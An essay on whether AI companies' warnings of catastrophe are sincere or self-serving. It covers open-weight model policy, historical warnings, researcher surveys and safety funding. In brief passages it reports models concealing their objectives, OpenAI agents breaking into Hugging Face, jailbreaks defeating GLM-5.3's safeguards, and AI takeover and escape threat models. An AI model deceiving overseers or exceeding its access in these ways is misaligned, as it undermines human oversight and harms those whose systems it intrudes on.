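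In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2. Altman had delayed them for more safety tests, noting that nobody can take weights back once they are released. The company's researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it fell short of the level OpenAI considers high-risk. The models were weaker than the ones OpenAI sold, so releasing them did little harm to its business. But the test is a useful precedent because it examined what an attacker could turn the model into, rather than assuming that its safeguards would survive.

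### The ban that nobody asked for

A better test came in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones. The Trump administration considered banning such models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organizations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions." They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in an open model. By early August the letter had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

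OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined within days. Anthropic never signed, and David Sacks was among those who accused it of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, replied in a statement the company published on 27 July. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed the ban on open-weight models. He thought it would not stop criminals, because they are rarely legitimate American businesses, and admitted that the ban would protect companies like his from competition.

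So the three leading closed companies all publicly opposed a ban that would have removed some of their cheapest competitors. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the pretext theory. It is weaker against a subtler form, because Amodei asked for three other measures:

- tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China
- a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one
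- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

The first two would slow the Chinese companies that make the strongest open models, and the second would also protect Anthropic's own work from copying. Amodei gives a reason that doesn't depend on openness: an authoritarian government might gain military superiority. He says that a secret model handed to the Chinese army could be more dangerous than a published one. His position is coherent, but it also benefits his company.

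The tests could have neutral rules and still favor closed models. If testers examine each model as its developer offers it, Anthropic can rely on filters and on monitoring its users, while an open model has to be safe even after other people have removed its safeguards. Two equally capable models could therefore get different results. That would be unfair unless the open model is more dangerous in practice, in which case the result is correct even though it helps Anthropic.

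### Who profits from open weights

Supporters of open-weight models have money at stake too. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubted the high-minded language on all sides. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia. Replit, which builds its services on other companies' models, expects Chinese competition to lower prices. OpenAI may have signed mainly to keep the government from deciding which models companies can offer.

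Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) adds that many businesses running open models on their own computers have no alternative to Nvidia's chips, whereas Google and Amazon design their own. Every model developer among the first 25 signatories had already published weights.

Meta's interest is less direct. In a 2024 essay quoted by Gruber (2024), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that opening the Llama models would keep Meta from being locked into a competitor's closed system, and that outsiders would build tools to improve them. Meta earns its money from advertising, so a free model costs it few sales while undercutting companies that charge. In July 2025, when Meta was spending heavily to catch up with the leading AI companies, Zuckerberg cited safety and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." A year later he was defending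 openness again. Critics who think Anthropic uses safety as a pretext should also ask whether Meta did so in 2025.

The case for open-weight models, like the case against them, has both sincere and self-interested supporters. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2026), which gains nothing from open models, says it has worked to destroy Meta's business model and almost never agrees with Zuckerberg, but has to agree with him on this subject. It regards open AI as a defense against oligarchs.

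### Too dangerous to distribute or too dangerous to centralize

The most direct argument about motives came in August 2026, when Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point." Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, also denied it and said economic concentration was Anthropic's greatest fear. Baker's claim is secondhand and nobody has produced a recording, so it deserves little weight.

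In the dispute that followed, as TechFeed summarizes it, Baker argued that there are only two ways to deal with a dangerous AI. People can leave it to a few companies and politicians because it is too dangerous to distribute, or spread it as widely as possible because it is too dangerous to concentrate. He preferred to spread it, because history gives little reason to trust absolute power. Zuckerberg had made the same argument in *The Wall Street Journal* in July, warning against "hoping that an absolute power will benevolently provide for humanity." Reece (2026) found this ironic coming from the head of a company that had concentrated so much power over the web.

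Amodei called Baker's dilemma a false choice. He argued that institutions such as courts can restrain the powerful without handing everything to one owner, and he compared the alternative to mob justice. He said the leading models would face the strictest tests under Anthropic's proposals, which would help companies trying to catch up. He also argued that AI concentrates power whether or not governments regulate it, because better models need more computing power. Open weights, he wrote, "simply shift the concentration somewhat" toward whoever owns the most chips.

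Baker's dilemma is false for AI as a whole. Many companies make explosives, for example, and the law still controls who may buy them. But the dilemma is closer to true for model weights, since a file that anyone can copy is difficult to license. A government could delay a release or limit early access to trusted users, but it cannot regain control of a model after it is published.

Open weights spread the power to keep using AI much more than the power to build it. Amodei is right that a free model doesn't give a small company the means to train the next one, but he understates how much it protects the company's access to AI. When export controls took Anthropic's best models offline in June, customers who relied on them had to wait. No official or executive could have switched off a model those customers had already downloaded. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an essay from Ng's education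 company DeepLearning.AI, made a similar complaint about Anthropic itself, citing sudden rule changes such as compulsory 30-day retention of users' data.

Sacks, who took Baker's side, predicted that an agency for AI would leave models in long queues while China ignored the rules. Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules. The comparison fits closed models better than open ones. A restaurant can fix its kitchen after a bad inspection, but the developer of an open model can't fix copies that other people hold.

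### From a missing danger to a measurable one

If warnings about open models were only a pretext, the danger probably would not have appeared, and for a while the evidence fitted that view. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, reported on open weights under an order from President Biden. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out later, and recommended that the government monitor the risk.

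In late 2026, the strongest open model for hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI estimated in October that it was six to seven months behind the best closed models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier tested slightly older models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

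A gap of half a year between closed and open models means that keeping a dangerous model closed delays criminals' access to the same ability but does not prevent it. The gap also complicates Amodei's claim that his rules would favor challengers. Strict tests for only the current leading models would mostly spare open developers, but tests for every model above a fixed level of danger would reach them about six months later.

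Anthropic researchers found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against protected Claude models (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic is a competitor, and the study makes its products look good. But an American government center also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The nonprofit SaferAI had already tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

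The signatories of the July letter were right that defenders benefit too, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. But it is doubtful that defenders benefit as much as attackers, at least for now. In September Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, although attacks had not risen to match the record number of software fixes (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

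Two months later the center reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. It attributed their lower cost largely to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers," who illicitly sell access to closed models (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is the best evidence that criminals use open models. It doesn't show how many attacks depended on them, and the existence of resellers shows that criminals can get access to closed models too. The center also said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

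In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had been released with open weights in April. He accused people who feared such a release of exaggerating, and pointed out that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level without causing a disaster. His claim was tested when a wave of serious software flaws came to light, which some called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view, but he admitted to being nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

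Lambert discusses an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. Mozilla had published security fixes but not yet delivered them to users, and the model used those fixes to build working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). A user could have lost files just by visiting a malicious page. He notes that a criminal would still have to lure people to the page. But many more criminals could manage a $1,000 attack than one that requires a team of experts.

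These findings make it hard to call the warnings about open models a mere pretext. They support testing such models before release and delivering software fixes faster, but they are a weak argument for banning all open models, most of which pose little danger. They also concern hacking, which falls far short of extinction. Amodei's gravest example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a vaccine takes much longer. The July letter's argument about defenders applies only to cybersecurity, so it does not address this example.

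Loss of control is a different problem. The programmer antirez believes that AI may soon be very dangerous, but ranks open weights as the least serious of its risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, while staff are testing a new model that nobody outside has seen. If he is right, a rule aimed only at open weights would not address the greater danger and would leave the closed companies to manage it themselves.

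## Warnings about AI before the AI companies

People warned that machines might take over long before anyone had an AI model to sell. The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would rule the world. The mathematician Alan Turing took up Butler's idea in a 1951 lecture. He argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should at some stage expect them "to take control." In a radio talk that year, he said people might keep such machines subservient by cutting the power at the right moments, and he expected the danger, if it came at all, within the next thousand years.

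Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, gave a more exact argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He described a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the person who had programmed it, so its maker no longer fully controlled what it did. Wiener warned that a machine may act so fast that people realize too late that they should have switched it off. It may also follow its instructions too literally. A machine told to maximize a bottle factory's production might bankrupt the owner with bottles nobody wants, and one trained on war games might win on points and sacrifice the nation. He wrote that we had better be sure that the purpose we give a machine is the one we want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it."

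This is close to what researchers now call the control problem. Wiener also worried about nearer harms, and in 1949 he had warned the head of the American autoworkers' union that automation would destroy jobs.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of an intelligence explosion. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a superior successor, which could do the same. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the hope that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine, though Good is often remembered for the warning. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the paper often drop that line and Good's condition that the machine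 be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." In notes from 1998, Good wrote that "survival" should probably be "extinction," because international competition would stop anyone from holding back.

Critics of today's AI companies find it suspicious that the same people promise that AI will save humanity and warn that it could cause a catastrophe. Good, a professor who had no such machine to sell, made both claims in a single paper.

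### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell

The idea had almost no organization behind it until 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was at first enthusiastic about superhuman AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his first essay on the subject to November 1996, when he was 17, and the institute originally aimed to speed up its arrival. He soon concluded that such an AI would be deadly unless its makers gave it the right goals from the start. In a 2008 chapter, he wrote that an AI need not hate people to kill them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

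Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, developed the worry in academic work. His 2002 paper defined existential risk and listed a superintelligence with badly chosen goals among the ways humanity might end, alongside nuclear war and engineered disease. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In a journal review, Brundage (2015) summarized the book as concluding that, without great care, the default outcome is "likely to be catastrophic". The book became a best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

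Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, brought the argument into computer science. He wrote in 2014 that a system told to optimize some things will often push whatever its instructions leave out to an extreme, which generalizes Wiener's example of the bottle factory. *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes him warning of "species-ending problems."

There was little money in warning about AI at the time. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each.

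### What the company leaders said first

Shane Legg discussed the danger of AI in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, and wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. DeepMind was about a year old and had nothing to sell in 2011, when he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in an interview on LessWrong and ranked an engineered pathogen second.

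Elon Musk's warnings are harder to separate from commercial interest, because he had already invested in DeepMind when he made them. In 2014 he called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat," as the *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes him, and he soon gave $10 million for research on the danger. In June 2014 he said that he put money into AI companies to keep an eye on them, not to earn a return.

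Sam Altman was running Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, when he wrote two blog posts about AI in early 2015. *Machine intelligence, part 1* called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He argued that a machine might wipe people out without being evil, just as people wash bacteria off their hands without any ill will toward them.

In his second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate the technology through a new agency, eight years before he asked the Senate for one. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the post to the first week of March. Altman wanted companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do. He suggested that beyond some point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network and have a person approve each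 round of self-improvement. He doubted that a little regulation would make American companies lose their lead, but by 2023 he was warning senators about that danger.

This is good evidence against the idea that Altman thought up licensing to protect OpenAI. But he hadn't held these views for long when he began to have a laboratory in mind. Emails released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that he proposed an AI project to Musk on 25 May 2015, reasoning that someone other than Google should do it first. In June, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reported Altman's remark that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies." He may have been half joking, but he already had both the fear and the business interest.

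### Amodei in 2013

Scott Alexander's strongest evidence is a conversation on 27 October 2013 that included Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. According to MIRI (2014), which edited and paraphrased the transcript, the others present were Yudkowsky, MIRI director Luke Muehlhauser, graduate student Jacob Steinhardt, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell. Alexander cites the 62-page document as proof that company leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies.

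The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), doesn't support a claim that strong. Amodei spent much of the meeting disagreeing with Yudkowsky, who was giving the warnings. Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy only because it is pursuing smiles, and that covers the world in smiley faces once it has the power. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI," because a machine able to make people smile would need a detailed model of what makes them happy. He suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would make simpler mistakes first, and that the work of making an AI safe might partly overlap with the work of making it function at all.

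He also expected people to be able to inspect an AI's plans and reject the bad ones, but Yudkowsky thought the AI's reasoning might be too alien or too long for anyone to follow. Amodei called this question, how transparent the machine's inner workings would be, the "linchpin point" of their disagreement. He accepted some of the theory, including that an error in a system that could rewrite itself could distort its purpose.

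The document shows that Amodei took the danger seriously enough to argue about it for most of a day, when he had no job in AI and nothing to gain. He was also much calmer then than he is now, when he warns that AI may destroy humanity. His alarm grew over the same years as his financial stake, which a critic may find suspicious. But his own test from 2013 offers another explanation. He was relying on transparency, and Anthropic now discloses in its prospectus that its models have become better at concealing their objectives.

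By July 2017, Dario Amodei was at OpenAI. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) reports his view that the most valuable safety research would also help solve present problems. This view fits poorly with the accusation that people like him use future risks to distract from present ones, but it is also convenient for a researcher at an AI laboratory.

### How much precedence proves

These texts show that AI companies did not invent the fear of AI catastrophe. Wiener had published the core of the argument 55 years before OpenAI existed. Andrew Ng said in 2023 that large technology companies were "creating fear" of extinction, and he was wrong if he meant that they had started it.

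The leaders did not arrive at their fear independently, which makes their early statements weaker evidence that it is well founded. Altman recommends Bostrom's book in his first post. In his second, he thanks Amodei ("especially Dario"), Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, three of the five people in the 2013 conversation, for reading drafts. The early worries of four executives may reflect one argument that spread through a small group of acquaintances.

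The age of an idea does not explain its later success. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces the argument that AI could cause human extinction to Good and Bostrom, as the argument's defenders do, but contends that it now serves mainly as an "ideological distraction" from the concentration of computing power. Both claims can be true, because an old idea can acquire a new use. Later evidence has weakened the paper's case that the danger is unreal. That case relied on the absence of any sign that AI was speeding up its own development, but in November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, most likely because AI was helping with the research.

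ChatGPT probably explains why such an obscure argument reached presidents and prime ministers, but not why this worry got so much attention. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky recalled suggesting an example for a chapter Bostrom was writing on machine ethics, in which a bank's neural network rejects black applicants without ever being told their race. He said that something like it had since happened. Algorithmic bias was thus an old concern in the same circle, yet in May 2023 the heads of three leading companies signed a statement about extinction and not one about bias. They may have thought extinction mattered more, or found it more comfortable to discuss, and the fact that the warnings predate the companies doesn't show which.

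The early warnings also can't show that what AI company leaders say now is free of self-interest. Altman had feared AI for a decade when he turned against requiring government approval in 2025.

### Companies founded out of fear

Critics do better to accept this history and point out that the people who spread the fear also helped create the industry. On this view, it is misleading to treat the warnings as earlier than the companies and independent of them.

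DeepMind is the first example. Legg and Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference, which Thiel helped pay for. Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first backers, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale.

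OpenAI began partly as a reaction to that sale. Musk and Altman feared that Google would control the most powerful AI, and they announced a non-profit that would advance the technology to benefit humanity and make it "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible." In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

Distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic. According to Alexander, Amodei led a faction at OpenAI that put safety first and usually lost to Greg Brockman's faction, which put the business first. Amodei kept insisting that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release. He and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large funding round.

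Altman supported the critics' point in 2023 when he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else," by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funded and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman enjoys provoking his critics and may have exaggerated, but the record of early investors partly confirms his account.

The best historical support for the functional version of the hype claim is that talk of catastrophe convinced a few rich people that AGI was possible, years before most investors took it seriously, and some of them paid for attempts to build it. In his second post, Altman hoped for regulation that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys," already drawing the distinction that Vitalik Buterin thinks tempts sincere people to gather power.

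The same history is evidence against the version of the claim in which the warnings are deliberate hype. Musk and Tallinn have said that they invested partly to watch over the technology or to have a voice in its safety, which makes sense only if they were afraid of it. Amodei quarreled with his colleagues over releasing software, which an executive would not need to do if he were only pretending to be frightened in order to sell it. Fear also explains the early investments much better than the later ones. By the time Google bought DeepMind, the company had software that taught itself to play Atari games, and Google could judge that software without relying on Bostrom's arguments.

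People who feared AI also disagreed about building it. In the month OpenAI was announced, Alexander attacked its plan to spread AI widely in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He imagined the inventors of an easily built nuclear weapon mailing instructions to every household to prevent a monopoly, after which both hemispheres blow up within a week. Yudkowsky later said that OpenAI's launch had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival.

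## Who funds the people who warn

By 2026 the people warning of catastrophe ranged from chief executives with shares in AI companies to protesters who wanted those companies to stop. If the warnings were mainly advertising, they should come mostly from people who profit from AI.

| Who | What they could gain or lose | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Executives with equity, such as Dario Amodei | Much of their wealth rises and falls with their company's value | Compulsory tests, government power to block a model, a slower pace |
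| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | Risked about $2 million in equity; now runs a nonprofit that needs donors | Openness about what companies are building, protection for employees who speak out |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | Left a leading laboratory in 2021 to found a nonprofit | Tests for dangerous abilities, with limits that depend on the results |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | Probably gave up millions in equity; gained a huge audience | More responsible conduct from OpenAI and Anthropic |
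| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | Gave up a job at Google; already wealthy and famous | Regulation, and far more computing power for safety research |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | Runs a nonprofit laboratory that safety donors helped start | International rules, and AI designed to have no goals of its own |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Has a university salary; a safety donor helped start his research center | Proof that a system is safe before its release |
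| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI | Salaries and book sales depend on interest in the danger | An international ban on building superintelligence |
| PauseAI, a protest group | Members and donations | An international pause on training the most powerful models |

The people with the most equity make some of the mildest demands, and those who want a complete halt have no AI company. This pattern fits poorly with the hype claim, because the most frightening warnings come from people who want to end the industry's main business. It is more consistent with Dave Karpf's suspicion that executives' interests influence which remedies they prefer. But people who think the danger is extreme are less likely to run an AI company, so the pattern could arise even if nobody's views were influenced by money.

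### What it costs to leave

Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. Alexander notes that refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public, so he probably lost less than he risked. But he could not have counted on that when he refused, and few people would risk so much money for a warning they didn't believe.

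Coxon is a less certain case, because Alexander says only that he "likely" gave up millions. Start-up employees usually earn their shares over several years, and those who leave keep only the shares they have already earned. If Coxon kept any, he was threatening their value shortly before Anthropic's planned initial public offering.

Coxon also addressed the hype claim in the resignation thread reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and express more fear in private. The intentional version of the accusation predicts the opposite. This is one man's account, but he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and no longer needed to please either.

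Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and later put the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at "50/50." Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." Christiano has no company to promote, but he has ties to people who do. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with Christiano and Dario Amodei. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who is now Anthropic's president. Christiano later served as a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board.

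Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked for Google for a decade and left in 2023 so that he could speak freely. He was 75 and cited his age as another reason, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have. His case is still good evidence against a plot, since Google gained nothing obvious when its most famous AI scientist quit and estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that AI destroys humanity.

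These resignations show that some insiders believe the warnings strongly enough to give up their jobs. They don't show how common the belief is, because interviewers rarely ask people who leave an AI laboratory for a better salary what they think about the risk of extinction.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

Alexander's broader evidence is a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. They questioned 1,580 AI researchers in 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The respondents had presented papers at major conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Some 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

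AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the exact questions from the nearly identical 2023 survey. Each respondent received one of three versions of the question at random. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause such an outcome, the second asked about human inability to control advanced AI, and the third asked about the next 100 years. Everyone also received a question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)." The median answer was 5 percent on three of the four questions and 10 percent on the other.

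The main question is broader than extinction because it includes "disempowerment". A researcher who expects people to survive but lose control of their future could answer 50 percent without expecting anyone to die. The usual definition of existential risk is similarly broad, but newspapers often reduced the question to extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of headlines in January 2024 about a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. AI Impacts accepts that such shortening can mislead, and says some respondents' comments mentioned disasters other than extinction.

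The 2023 results also show that worried researchers are not necessarily hostile to AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 68 percent of the 2,778 respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Almost half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Between 38 and 51 percent of all respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The "over half" figure for 2024 may therefore be only a small increase.

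Most of the researchers contacted did not answer, which is the survey's most obvious weakness. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people and heard from 15 percent. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress," and it paid respondents, typically $50, so that the survey would not attract only those who cared about the danger. The median answer was also 5 percent among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of superhuman machines. So activists probably did not inflate the result, but it rests partly on guesses by people who had barely considered the question.

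This defense is weaker for 2024. AI Impacts says in a footnote that it offered tens of thousands of people a link to explain why they would not take part that year. If at least 20,000 people were invited, 1,580 answers would be a response rate of less than 8 percent, about half the 2023 rate. Only 12 people seem to have used the link, and two of them objected to how such research might be used, for example in campaigns to slow AI.

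Some people also handle small probabilities badly. AI Impacts cites a 2023 experiment in which Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in X." Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people asked for a percentage. AI Impacts adds that nobody has repeated this result, as far as it knows, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 percent than 5. Those points are reasonable, but the experiment is still a good reason not to treat the 5 percent as a measurement of the danger.

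*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Grace's survey. It analyzed 4,260 survey responses from the summer of 2024 and included the question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent misinformation. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, which overlaps with the extinction worry. O'Donovan and colleagues think Grace's survey, run by an organization focused on existential risk, pushed people to make predictions and left little room for other concerns.

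The two results are compatible, because a person can think there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in some distant decade and still worry most about fraud next year. The O'Donovan survey has the lower response rate of the two large surveys. Its stated rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 people analyzed were about 4 percent of those invited. Still, the survey shows that extinction takes up much more of the public debate than of most researchers' worries, which supports the distraction claim.

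The most useful evidence on motive is AI Impacts' 2023 comparison of researchers in industry and universities. Both groups put the median probability of AI catastrophe at 5 percent or more. If company salaries caused the alarm, academics should have given noticeably lower estimates.

Later studies also find concern outside the companies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. But a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

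### The donors

A critic can accept that researchers are worried and still ask who made their worry prominent. In Techdirt's *2024*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that the movement to prevent human extinction from AI is "top-down" and depends on a few billionaires, mainly Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. She links them to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. She estimates that effective altruism has put $1.6 billion into hundreds of organizations, including $7.5 million for Kurzgesagt, a popular YouTube channel that makes animated science videos.

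About $780 million of her total came from Open Philanthropy, including grants for work on other global catastrophes and for recruiting people to do it. Another $665 million was a single gift to the Future of Life Institute, which the institute did not spend all at once. The total is still very large for a field that had so little a decade earlier, and it helps explain how a small group of worried people became so influential.

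The largest donors are Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their fortune supplied most of the $7 billion given away by Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Much of the $7 billion went to global health and animal welfare. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* puts the couple's giving to AI safety at about $336 million, though the site's figures for their total giving are slightly inconsistent.

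Meta has mostly played down the danger of AI, so money from Facebook is an odd source for a campaign to promote AI companies. But several of the donors also invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round, and Moskovitz took part. Longterm Wiki reports that in 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake worth $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle. If so, the couple can no longer keep the profits, but their causes still benefit when Anthropic grows. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares in 2022, the same year his foundation was funding safety groups. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy managers sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to help repay its customers.

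Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, rejects the idea that it serves Anthropic. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith, adding that Coefficient has less personal stake than others in the feud between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He argues that philanthropy has to pay for safety work because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. His best example is Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyze the incident. An investigator that relied on OpenAI for most of its budget would have been less credible.

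Independence may become harder to keep. Smith describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of two main channels for money from AI share sales. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that this money depends on the companies listing their shares, and OpenAI has since postponed its sale.

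A safety group that expects donations from Anthropic's staff has a reason to want the company's share price to be high. That would tempt it to soften its criticism of Anthropic, or to prefer rules the company can accept over a complete halt. This can happen without bribery, because donors can give to the groups they find reasonable. It would probably make the movement milder, which is a different danger from the exaggerated alarm that Weiss-Blatt describes.

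The Future of Life Institute has a different patron, Vitalik Buterin. In 2021 he gave it a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent him the coins unasked. According to Techdirt, the institute converted them into $665 million with the help of FTX and its sister company. The institute says that the gift was unconditional and that it takes no money from big technology companies. It published the pause letter two years after the gift. Buterin seems unlikely to be secretly promoting the industry, since he distrusts even the plans of the "good" companies.

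The policies that the donors' grantees propose also fit poorly with the idea that they work for the AI companies. Techdirt reports that the institute proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's later threshold. The Center for AI Safety once proposed banning open-source models above 10^23. Weiss-Blatt objects that this would have outlawed Meta's Llama 2, which now looks harmless. Her objection is a good one, and the ban would have removed some of the closed-model companies' competitors. But the lower thresholds for strict regulation would also have covered the leading companies' own models, and OpenAI and Google opposed even the much looser SB 1047.

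### Fellows in Congress

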